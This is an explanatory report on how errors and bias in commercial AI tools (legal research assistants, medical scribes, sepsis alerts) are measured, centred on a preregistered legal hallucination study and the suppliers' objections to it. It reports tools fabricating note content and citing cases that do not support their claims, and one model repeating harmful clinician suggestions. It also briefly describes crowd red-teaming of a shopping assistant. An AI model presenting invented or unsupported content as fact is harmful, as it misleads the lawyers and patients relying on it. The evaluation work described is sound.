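# Measuring Errors and Bias in Deployed Domain-Specific AI Tools

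## What is an AI tool's error profile, and why is one accuracy figure not enough?

Specialised AI tools are products that companies sell for use in one field, where a person in that field should review the output before acting on it. A legal research assistant such as Lexis+ AI answers lawyers' plain-language questions with citations to cases and statutes. A note-writing tool, or AI scribe, drafts the entry for a patient's record from the audio of a medical consultation. A sepsis alert estimates every few minutes how likely a hospital patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and warns staff when the score passes a set level. In medicine alone, the US regulator has cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled tools, according to *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026).

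A tool's error profile describes what kinds of errors it makes, how often, in what circumstances, for whom and with what consequences. Accuracy, the share of outputs that are right, reduces all of this to one number. When the thing a tool looks for is rare, that number can be high even if the tool never finds it.

### The product and the model inside it

Most tools that write are built on a large language model, often one made by another company. The supplier adds standing instructions (the system prompt), an interface and usually a retrieval step, which searches a database and passes the documents it finds to the model along with the user's question. Each of these layers can introduce errors. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool returned a real case by a different judge.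 One party in that case was named William Luther and the word "judge" appeared nine times, so the search had probably matched on those words. The language model then described the case as one of Wilgarten's notable opinions. A test of the model alone, without the database, could not have revealed this failure.

Even without retrieval, the same model can behave differently inside a product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the chat products and the API, which programmers use to reach the model directly. They switched off web search and other tools where the products allowed it. Across seven systems and nine standard tests, the products scored 3.4 percentage points lower than the API on average, and their answers were less consistent when the researchers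 repeated a question. Some rankings also changed. On one test of commonsense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but scored slightly lower than Haiku in the chat product. Adding the system prompts that circulate publicly for these products barely changed the accuracy gap.

Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both routes led to exactly the same version of each model, so part of the gap may be a difference between models. That matters for explaining the gap, but much less for a buyer, who gets whatever version the product runs. The product does not always perform worse. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chat systems respond to users drifting into delusion, found that ChatGPT-4o referred people to help 40 times as often in the chat product as through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the differences were much smaller, and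 the product showed more harmful behaviour than the API.

This evidence comes from general chat systems. Specialised tools usually put more layers around the model, so there is at least as much reason to test them whole, though the size of the gap could be quite different. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) uses the term "product-level evaluation" for a test that covers the model, the interface and the context of use. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) says a published score should come with the tools, memory, retrieval, prompts and versions behind it, as well as the model's name. Medical research has mostly tested AI under conditions further removed from practice. Handler describes a review of more than 500 medical AI studies in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data.

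### Kinds of error

A tool that only raises flags can make two kinds of error. It can flag a patient who does not have the condition, which is a false alarm, or fail to flag a patient who does, which is a miss.

Tools that write can fail in more ways. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, ran seven note-writing products on eight acted consultations and checked each note against a transcript. A note that records "no chest pain" when nobody mentioned chest pain contains a fabrication, meaning content that nothing in the source supports. Leaving out that the patient gets up at night to urinate is an omission. Writing that symptoms have lasted a week when the patient said a year is a wrong detail. These categories can overlap. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) reports a tool that changed a 145 mg dose to 160 mg,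 which is plainly a wrong detail. It also reports a note that recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known". The study classed the allergy error as wrong content, but a reviewer could defend calling it an omission.

Legal research tools can also produce unsupported citations, where the source is real but does not back the claim. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, a tool correctly answers that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A lawyer who checks only that the case exists would miss the error. A tool can also refuse a question it could have answered. Refusing is sometimes right, though, and Magesh and colleagues gave credit for refusing a question based on a false premise if the tool reported that it had found no relevant sources.

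People call several of these errors "hallucinations", but they don't agree on which ones. Magesh and colleagues apply the word to any answer that contains a false statement or an unsupported citation. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which is true only if the word means a link to a document that does not exist. Draper and colleagues use it for content with no basis in the recording and count wrong details separately. Two suppliers could therefore both publish a hallucination rate of 2% after counting different kinds of error.

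### Flags against truth

For tools that flag cases, the standard measures all come from one small table that compares the tool's flags with the truth. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the real example of a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. Here a flag means an estimate of 10% or more, a level at which many doctors would choose more extensive surgery. The reference standard, which counts as the truth, is whether the tumour turned out to be cancerous.

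| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 | 164 (false alarms) | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 (misses) | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the tool flags, is 414 out of 434, or 95%. Specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, is 296 out of 460, or 64%. Both are calculated down the columns, which group cases and non-cases by their true status, and nobody knows that status at the moment of decision. A doctor looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. It is calculated along the top row and is 414 out of 578, or 72%. Accuracy combines the correctly flagged cases and the correctly unflagged non-cases, which make up 710 out of 894 results, or 79%.

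About half of these women had cancer. Most conditions that tools look for are far rarer, which makes the positive predictive value much lower. For example, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity could be given two sets of 1,000 cases, one in which 100 have the condition and one in which only 10 do.

| | 100 real cases (10%) | 10 real cases (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 90 | 9 |
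| Real cases missed | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Non-cases left unflagged | 810 | 891 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of a tool that never flags | 90% | 99% |

Nothing about the tool has changed between the columns, yet its flags go from being right half the time to being right about one time in twelve. The false alarms come from the large healthy group, which has grown slightly, from 900 to 990, while the correct flags come from the small sick group, which has shrunk tenfold. In general:

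positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of all cases that are real.

The bottom row of the table shows why accuracy alone is not a reliable measure. A tool that never flags anyone misses every case, but it is right about every healthy person. Its accuracy therefore equals the working tool's at 10% prevalence and is much higher at 1%.

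The same arithmetic applies in hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial alert, on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of encounters, so an alert that never fired would have been about 97% accurate. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the tool caught 60% of sepsis cases. At Oregon Health & Science University, specificity was then 88% and the positive predictive value was 26%. MetroHealth in Cleveland had a higher specificity, 96%, but a lower positive predictive value, 20%, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients.

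In the same study, with sensitivity held at 60%, specificity ranged from 83% to 96% across the four sites. The sites used nominally the same product, but each had tuned it on its own past patients. These results give reason to doubt that sensitivity and specificity are fixed properties of a test, as textbooks often treat them, with only the predictive value depending on the population.

The measured error rate also depends on the unit counted. The sepsis model issues a new score every 15 minutes, so evaluators can check whether each flagged hospital stay ended in sepsis or whether each separate score was right. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports both for version 2. The positive predictive value was 14.5% by stay but about 4% by prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The prediction-level figure is probably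 closer to what a nurse experiences if the hospital doesn't silence repeat alerts.

None of these shares reflects how much harm an error does. A miss and a false alarm rarely do equal harm, so choosing a threshold involves judging how many false alarms are acceptable for each correct flag. In the ovarian case, flagging at 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer that gets the right one. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which makes this judgement explicit. At the 10% threshold, it subtracts a ninth of the false alarms from the number of correct flags. The model scores 414 minus a ninth of 164, about 396. Extensive surgery for every woman would score 434 minus a ninth of 460, about 383. (Dividing by the 894 women gives the usual form, 0.44 against 0.43.) The model is therefore modestly better than operating extensively on everyone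 at that threshold. The difference in accuracy is much larger, 79% against 49%.

### Calibration

Many tools give a probability with or instead of a flag. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match actual outcomes. If a tool gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them should turn out to have the condition. If 30 do, the tool understates the risk, and a doctor who relies on the number will withhold treatment too often.

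A tool can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Given one woman with cancer and one without, the ovarian model assigned the higher probability to the woman with cancer 91% of the time. But its probabilities added up to only about 353 cancers when there were 434, and it underestimated risk across almost the whole range. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every probability by 100 would leave the ranking unchanged, yet it would make women at extreme risk appear to have almost none. Conversely, a tool that gives every patient the average risk is right on average but doesn't help with decisions, because it can't separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

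Accuracy can fall even when a model's predicted probabilities improve. After Van Calster and colleagues adjusted the model so that its estimates matched outcomes more closely, its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell markedly. With higher estimates, the model detected more of the cancers but also put more healthy women above the threshold, and accuracy gives each of those false positives the same weight as a missed cancer.

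### Two senses of bias

The ovarian model tends to estimate too low, which is a bias in the statistical sense. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US standards agency NIST, describe this as a systematic distortion, unlike random error, which evens out over many cases. They also describe the legal sense, in which bias means discrimination, such as treating someone worse because of race or sex. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) calls the two "error biases" and "inequality biases", and notes that phrases like "racial bias" nearly always refer to inequality. Plainer names are consistent error and group disparity. A group disparity is a difference between groups of people in a tool's errors or recommendations.

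Consistent error and group disparity can each occur without the other. Suppose the true risk of some complication is 20% for everyone. A tool that predicts 15% for every patient has a consistent error but no group disparity. A second tool predicts 15% for women and 25% for men. If it is used on equal numbers of women and men, its average prediction is exactly right, so a check for consistent error over all patients would miss the problem, even though women would get too little care.

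Official definitions do not always separate the two senses of bias. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, defined AI bias as a tendency to produce systematically incorrect results that can affect "all or a subset" of the intended patients, which covers both senses. The international standard ISO/IEC 24027 defines bias as "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects ...". Read literally, this includes every tool that works, since a sepsis alert has to treat septic and healthy patients differently. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024), which quotes the standard, therefore separates the differences a tool needs for its task from unwanted ones. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) found that researchers use both technical and social meanings,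 with no shared framework. A supplier's claim that its tool "shows no bias" is therefore hard to interpret unless the supplier explains which sense it tested.

### The parts of an error profile

A full error profile describes the types of error a tool makes, how often and in what circumstances each occurs, whom it affects, and how severe it is, along with the tool's version and the test date. Any of these details can change what a user should do.

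The type, frequency and severity of errors have to be considered together. In the test by Draper and colleagues, omissions made up 84% of all errors in the notes. Four doctors rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal), and 19% of fabrications averaged 4 or more, compared with only 5% of omissions. Omissions still made up 60% of the serious errors because there were so many of them. A busy doctor who went by the severity rates alone might check only for invented content, and would then miss the omissions.

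An average can hide large differences between circumstances. The same seven products made a median of zero errors on a consultation about headaches and five on one about a rash. This may be because the diagnosis was clear in the first and uncertain in the second, but it is hard to be sure from a single acted recording of each.

Some errors fall mainly on particular people. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two note-writing tools on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. The first tool carried 11 of them into the note and the second carried 12. Of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, the first tool repeated 8 and the second repeated all 10. Of the 10 in interpreting the clinician's words, they repeated 3 and 2. These numbers are small, but only patients who need an interpreter face this risk, and an error rate averaged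 over all patients would barely reflect it.

Version and date belong in the profile because products change. At the same 60% sensitivity, Wong and colleagues found positive predictive values of 7% to 14% for the first version of the sepsis model and 13% to 26% for the second. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still on the first, so "the Epic sepsis alert" referred to two rather different tools. The FDA warns that performance can also drift while the software stays the same, when the equipment or systems that feed it data change. Legal tools change quickly too. LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI soon after Magesh and colleagues finished testing the first in April 2024, so their figures do not cover the newer version.

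## How can outsiders test a commercial tool they cannot see inside?

An outside tester usually doesn't know which model a commercial tool runs on, what instructions that model receives or what customers ask it, but can still put questions to the product, record the answers and mark them. Magesh and colleagues did this in what they describe as the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools. They tested Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, the general model GPT-4. A preprint came out in May 2024 and the journal article in 2025.

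### Getting access

Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool searches cases, statutes and regulations, while its Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and checklists written by the company's own lawyers. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, which it was then selling to law firms but not offering for research or teaching. Of the two, the preprint therefore covered only Ask Practical Law AI. The company granted access after the preprint appeared, and the researchers added the Westlaw results within about a week.

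Firms that buy a tool can test it without asking anyone, but the public may learn little from the results. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing one product without developing "hard metrics", because checking the answers took so much work.

Contracts limit testing too. LexisNexis's terms of service prohibit programmatic access, so testers may not send questions by script. Magesh and colleagues pasted each question by hand into the chat window of each legal tool, about 600 times, and they give restricted access as one reason their test was small. A contract can also restrict what a tester publishes. Database companies have long used licence terms, known as DeWitt clauses, that forbid customers to publish performance tests without permission. The clauses are named after a computer scientist whose 1980s tests displeased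 Oracle. A buyer who wants to test an AI tool and share the results should look for both kinds of term before signing.

If a supplier offers a developer interface (an API), a script can send thousands of questions through it. But the API bypasses some of the product's layers, which can include safeguards. This became a point of dispute just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, when NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), an account of NPR's story, the Dewey Square Group ran the test for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. About 14% of the answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated, and about 6% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in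 ten.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the testers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable. Bot Mutiny gives no figures for that comparison, so it is hard to know how close they were.

The objection is plausible in principle. Anthropic had recently changed the default instructions on Claude's website to improve replies to people asking for voting advice, and a tester using the API would not get those instructions. But that change was about whom to vote for, and the disputed error rate was for questions about deadlines and procedures. A safeguard mentioned in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which directs people to accurate voting information, is more relevant if it works only in the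 consumer product. Even so, a product's extra layers do not always help. When Wang and colleagues sent the same questions to consumer products and through the API, the products scored slightly worse on average.

In January 2024, about 50 experts tested five models on common election questions through developer interfaces (APIs) and rated half the answers inaccurate. Their Las Vegas Sun article, *AI doesn't have all the answers*, acknowledged that APIs don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. A tester who needs an API to ask many questions can run a random sample of them through both the API and the website, and publish both error rates.

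The legal study has a similar problem. Magesh and colleagues used GPT-4 through its API and told it to cite cases and "not hedge unless absolutely necessary". They wanted answers comparable to the legal tools', but telling a model not to hedge may well produce more false statements. Their figure for GPT-4 is therefore not an error rate for ChatGPT as lawyers used it.

### Choosing the questions

The test had 202 questions of four types:

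- General legal research (80 questions), such as practice questions for the bar exam or a request to list the four factors of fair use in copyright law.
- Questions whose answer depends on place or time (70), such as whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult.
- Questions with a false premise (22). One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached a solar panel.
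- Factual recall (30), such as the year of a decision or the judge who wrote it.

The researchers took 20 questions from a bar exam course and 20 from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks for language models. They wrote or adapted the other 162. They made the set hard on purpose, partly because lawyers most need research help with hard questions and partly because Thomson Reuters had said that its Westlaw tool avoided hallucinations and LexisNexis had made its "hallucination-free" claim. Hard questions are a fair test of a claim that something never happens, since a few clear failures are enough to refute it.

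They are much less use for estimating how often a lawyer will meet an error in ordinary work. Magesh and colleagues say so themselves, and point out that only the suppliers know what customers really ask. The choice of questions makes a large difference. The study's published counts give these hallucination rates by type of question, in the broad sense that includes unsupported citations:

| Question type | Questions | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw's tool | Ask Practical Law AI |
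|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | 20% | 34% | 14% |
| Place or time | 70 | 19% | 41% | 26% |
| False premise | 22 | 18% | 23% | 5% |
| Factual recall | 30 | 3% | 17% | 13% |

Lexis+ AI had an overall rate of 17%. If half the questions had been general research and half factual recall, its rate would have been about 12% with the same answers.

### Deciding what counts as right

For some questions, the researchers took the reference standard from existing sources. These were answer keys from the bar exam course and LegalBench, and a public database of court decisions that listed when each was issued and who wrote it. For 20 questions about well-known legal doctrines, they relied on their own knowledge.

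An answer key can check only the main answer, though, and these tools write several paragraphs with citations. The graders therefore marked correctness and citation support separately. They marked an answer incorrect if it contained any false statement, even one that did not matter to the question. For correct answers, they also marked the support from the cited sources as valid, missing or false.

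The two marks combine into three results:

- Accurate: correct, with valid support.
- Incomplete: a refusal, an irrelevant reply, or a correct answer without the necessary citations.
- Hallucinated: incorrect, or correct with a citation that does not support it.

Checking whether a citation supports a tool's answer requires reading the cited case. Westlaw's tool, for example, stated that the Supreme Court of Nebraska had reversed a US Supreme Court decision. A state court cannot do that on a question of federal law, and the Nebraska decision did not mention the other case. The researchers decided not to use language models for the marking, partly because models could not reliably distinguish a court's ruling from its passing remarks.

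Under these rules, the graders counted a partly correct answer as correct if nothing in it was false, even when it left out something relevant to the question. The hallucination rate is therefore a very poor measure of omissions, which were by far the most common error in the note-writing tools that Draper and colleagues tested. The graders were stricter about case citations, and marked an answer incorrect if a citation lacked the year or court.

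### Registering the plan and running the questions

Testers who try questions out first can unintentionally keep the ones that a product fails. Preregistration guards against this by having the tester deposit the questions and the plan with a public registry before running the test, so that readers can compare the plan with what happened. Magesh and colleagues registered theirs on 22 March 2024 and ran the questions on every system except Westlaw's over the following month.

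They disclosed two departures from their registered plan. They had tried one question, about the standard courts apply in abortion cases, before registering. They also reworded 15 questions afterwards, mostly to specify a federal rather than a state court. Excluding the reworded questions lowers the rates only slightly, from 17% to 16% for Lexis+ AI and from 33% to 31% for Westlaw's tool.

Registration was especially useful in testing the Westlaw tool. The researchers ran it between 23 and 27 May 2024, after the dispute with Thomson Reuters had begun, but they had fixed the questions two months earlier, so nobody could reasonably suspect them of choosing questions to make the tool look bad.

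The researchers opened a new conversation for each question so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and saved the full text of each reply. The date of each test also matters, because they noticed answers changing during the study, particularly those from Lexis+ AI. Asking a question also shows it to the supplier, who could fix that one answer without fixing the weakness behind it. The researchers have kept a random half of their questions and results unpublished, which limits how far models can learn the answers from public data, but a supplier can still look at its own logs.

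### Blinding the graders

A grader who knows which company's tool wrote an answer may mark it more harshly or more kindly. Blinding means withholding that kind of information from graders. In the legal study, one of three graders marked each answer. A fourth grader then marked a random sample of 48 answers using only the written instructions, without seeing the first marks, and gave the same final result for about 85% of them.

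This check hid the earlier marks from the grader, which tests whether the instructions are clear enough for someone else to apply. It does not protect against favouring one company, and Magesh and colleagues describe no attempt to hide the product's name. Hiding the product's identity completely would have been difficult, because Lexis+ AI often cites cases by LexisNexis's own reference numbers and Westlaw's tool gave much longer answers than the others. A tester can still remove names, links and layout before grading. That would have been worth doing for at least the Westlaw answers, since Thomson Reuters was publicly criticising the study at about the time the team marked them.

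### The results and the role of chance

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw's tool | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

The three legal tools had hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, counting misreadings of real cases and reliance on overturned law. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same rate, but Ask Practical Law AI failed to give a complete answer to more than 60% of the questions. When it did give one, it hallucinated more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

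Answer length also affects the comparison. Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words per answer and Lexis+ AI averaged 219, and a single false statement failed the whole answer. If errors were equally likely in every word, Lexis+ AI's failure rate would have risen from 17% to roughly 25% at Westlaw's length. Length therefore probably explains part of the gap between the two tools, but not all of it.

A different set of 202 questions of the same kinds would have given somewhat different numbers. The usual way to express this sampling error is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. For a measured rate p on n questions, it is approximately:

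p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For Lexis+ AI, p is 34 ÷ 202, or 0.168, and the formula gives 0.168 ± 0.052. The true rate on questions like these could plausibly be from 12% to 22%. For Westlaw's tool, the interval is 26% to 39%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the tools, but a buyer should not give much weight to a gap of two or three points in a test of this size. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions. Measuring a rate of 17% to within one percentage point would take about 5,400 questions, which is hardly practical when people must paste in every question and read the cited cases.

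Error rates for small groups of questions are much less certain. Lexis+ AI erred on 4 of the 22 false-premise questions, or 18%. The simple formula is unreliable with so few questions, so the Wilson interval is more suitable, and it gives a range of about 7% to 39%.

The simple formula fails when a tool makes no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce no errors at least 5% of the time is close to 3 ÷ n. Lexis+ AI made no errors on the 20 LegalBench questions asking for a well-established legal rule, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15% on such questions. No errors on all 202 questions would have been compatible with an overall rate of up to 1.5%. To support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000 answers, a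 supplier would need about 3,000 answers in a row without an error.

A low hallucination rate can also mean that the tool rarely gave a complete answer. Ask Practical Law AI had no hallucinations on 20 questions about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another, but it didn't answer any of them completely. That result is no evidence that its answers would be reliable.

These calculations account only for chance in which questions were chosen, and they treat each question as independent. Ten of the 202 questions repeated others with irrelevant text added in front, so the true intervals are probably a little wider. A tool may also answer the same question differently on another day, and the researchers recorded only one answer from each tool to each question. Marking mistakes add some error too, though apparently not much here. When the team rechecked every hallucination, Ask Practical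 Law AI's accuracy rose from 19% to 20%.

### The suppliers' objections

Thomson Reuters objected first that the preprint had tested the wrong product. In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), it said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for researching cases and statutes, and that Westlaw's tool was the right one for that work. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) largely agreed, saying that Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI were not comparable. It also noted that the preprint quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero" but did not say that he meant the Westlaw tool, which the researchers had not tested.

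Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawNext that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to the Westlaw tool three times, which in his view showed how little transparency there was. According to the journal article, the company marketed the Practical Law database for general legal research.

Thomson Reuters was right that the preprint did not compare equivalent tools, but Westlaw's tool still hallucinated often in the proper comparison. It was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI (42% against 20%), but it also hallucinated about twice as often (33% against 17%) because it attempted far more of the questions.

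The company then reported about 90% accuracy in internal tests "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). A different definition of accuracy could explain part of the gap between this figure and 42%. But even if every incomplete answer had counted as accurate, Westlaw's tool would have reached only 67% in the outside test. The remaining 23 points must come from easier questions, more lenient marking or changes to the product. The quoted statement includes neither the questions nor the marking rules, so an outsider cannot tell which. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn, Westlaw's head of product, argued that the discussion should also consider how much harm errors do, which a simple error rate does not measure.

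LexisNexis told LawNext that the researchers had never contacted it, that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate, and that they had defined hallucination more widely than it did. Their definition was wider, but it is public, so a reader who prefers a narrower one can recount the published answers. The company also used the study in its marketing. The headline of LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) advertised accurate answers at "More Than Three Times" the rate of Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. The ratio is about one and a half against Westlaw's tool, which is the closer competitor.

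Thomson Reuters also wanted future testers to set benchmarks and definitions "in partnership with those working in the industry". Suppliers can help by explaining what a product is for and what customers ask, and doing so here would have avoided the argument over Practical Law. Letting them help decide what counts as an error is riskier. Magesh and colleagues point to facial recognition and hiring software, where audits led by suppliers missed serious problems. They would prefer something like the public testing of facial recognition systems by NIST, the US government's standards agency, but found no equivalent for legal AI.

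Suppliers have since replaced the products that the researchers tested in 2024, so the percentages should not guide a purchase now. Later outside tests, such as the Vals legal study, used different questions and a different mix of products, so their results can't be treated as updates to these. Anyone with a subscription could put the published half of the questions to the current tools, but with only about 100 questions, a measured rate of 17% would have a confidence interval of roughly 10% to 24%. Any supplier could also have tuned its product on those questions since then, so a fair retest would need new ones.

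## How are a tool's recurring failures found and ranked by harm?

A test like the one Magesh and colleagues ran produces a list of wrong answers. A lawyer or doctor can learn from the list how often a tool fails, but not when to be suspicious. So testers look for recurring failures, often called failure modes, which are errors that share a cause or circumstance. Someone who has seen a few of these errors can expect the next. Testers also have to judge which failures do the most harm.

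### From single errors to patterns

One approach is to sort every error into categories fixed in advance. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) took its categories from research on how doctors misjudge cases. It found errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations of AI reasoning. The most common errors included search satisficing (stopping once something plausible turns up) and premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too soon). Fixed categories make tools easy to compare, but evaluators can miss failures that no category covers.

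Many errors also fit more than one category. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, sorted the failures of twelve models on maths problems in eleven languages. Half of the failures fitted several categories, and the sorting program assigned each one to the first category that matched. Failures in which the model identified a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it made up anywhere from 26% to 76% of the total, depending only on the order in which the program tried the categories. A supplier that reports its tool's "main type of error" should therefore also report how many errors fitted several types, and whether the main type changes when the categories are tried in a different order.

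Beesetty also found that part of the pattern came from the test itself. The Bengali and Chinese translations of one problem omitted an essential clause, so models that solved the question as written appeared to share a reasoning failure.

Testers who suspect a particular failure can build cases to provoke it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined whether models repeat harmful suggestions that a doctor includes in the question. One version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39% of the mildly harmful suggestions, 31% of the severely harmful ones and 11% of those in the most serious group, "death". Targeted tests like these are a good way to confirm a suspicion, but the rates apply only when a doctor has made a harmful suggestion.

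Another option is to collect errors first and group them afterwards. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare each wrong answer with correct ones, find the first major error and give it a short label. The language model then merged the labels from about 7,000 failures by 83 models into 17 broader categories. The second most common category was leaving out something the task required, which the researchers say has received little attention. The method can miss later errors because it labels only the first major one in each answer.

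How failures are grouped depends on what the program compares. *ProbeLLM* (2026) reports that grouping failures by the text of the question mostly sorts them by topic, so it adds a description of what went wrong to the comparison. Some errors will not fit any group. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI scribes, left 55 of its 618 findings unassigned.

Users can do little with a broad label such as "logical reasoning error". *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) adapts the meetings where hospital staff review cases that went badly. It proposes recording what triggered each failure, how the tool produced the risk, how the failure affected care and what should change. A tool might detect a drug interaction but recommend the drug anyway, and the remedy could be an automatic interaction check and a review by a pharmacist.

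### Open search by experts and users

Experts can also examine a tool's answers without a fixed list. *ClinEdge* (2026) drew 18 recurring failures from a clinical team's notes on seven AI systems. One of the most dangerous was stopping after finding one abnormality in an image. On one hip X-ray, all seven systems missed a second fracture.

Ordinary users notice different things, because they use a tool in ways its makers did not plan for. Twitter invited the public to look for bias in its image-cropping algorithm in 2021, and more than 2,000 people later attacked chatbots at the DEF CON hacking conference. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, which describes this history, asked 71 people to make a shopping assistant fail, both with and without AI help. The AI proposed messages to try, pointed out possible failures and drafted the reports. With its help,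 the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. (These are not error rates for ordinary shoppers, since the testers were trying to cause failures.)

The testers often accepted the AI's assessments and reports with few changes. This is a weakness, especially because the AI helpers and the shopping assistant both ran on versions of Gemini 2.5 and could have missed the same failures. It is probably safest to use AI to suggest what to try and have people decide what counts as a failure.

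### Hidden stratification

All these methods start from errors that someone has noticed. A tool can also do badly on a type of case that nobody has labelled, while its average remains good. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) called this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their example was the label "lung cancer", which covers both solid tumours and subsolid ones, which look hazier on a scan. If a tool finds 95% of 900 solid tumours but only 75% of 100 subsolid ones, its overall sensitivity is 93%, and the test results won't show the gap if every tumour is labelled only "cancer".

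Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. They measured these differences in three ways: adding the missing subtype labels, looking for what the errors had in common, and using an algorithm to group similar images.

The usual check compares error rates across recorded attributes such as sex. This can reveal failures concentrated in a demographic group, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that it misses weaknesses tied to image features that clinical records leave out. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also cautions that clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have.

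### Automatic searches for weak subsets

Programs known as slice discovery methods look for weak subsets without needing labels for them. A typical method works as follows:

1. The tester runs the tool on cases with known answers and records its errors.
2. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm groups cases that are close together and that the tool gets wrong in similar ways.
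4. A person or a language model looks at each group and describes what its members share.

Researchers can test these methods on data where they already know the weak subsets, such as a bird classifier that does badly on land birds photographed against water. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, compared their own method with five others, including Domino and the method introduced in *HiBug2* (2025). For each known weak subset, they took the best-matching group and checked how many of its ten most typical images really belonged to that subset:

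| Method | Birds | Faces | Cats and dogs | Sums of digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 78% | 92% | 82% | 95% |
| Domino | 53% | 61% | 75% | 44% |
| HiBug2 | 25% | 60% | 40% | 55% |
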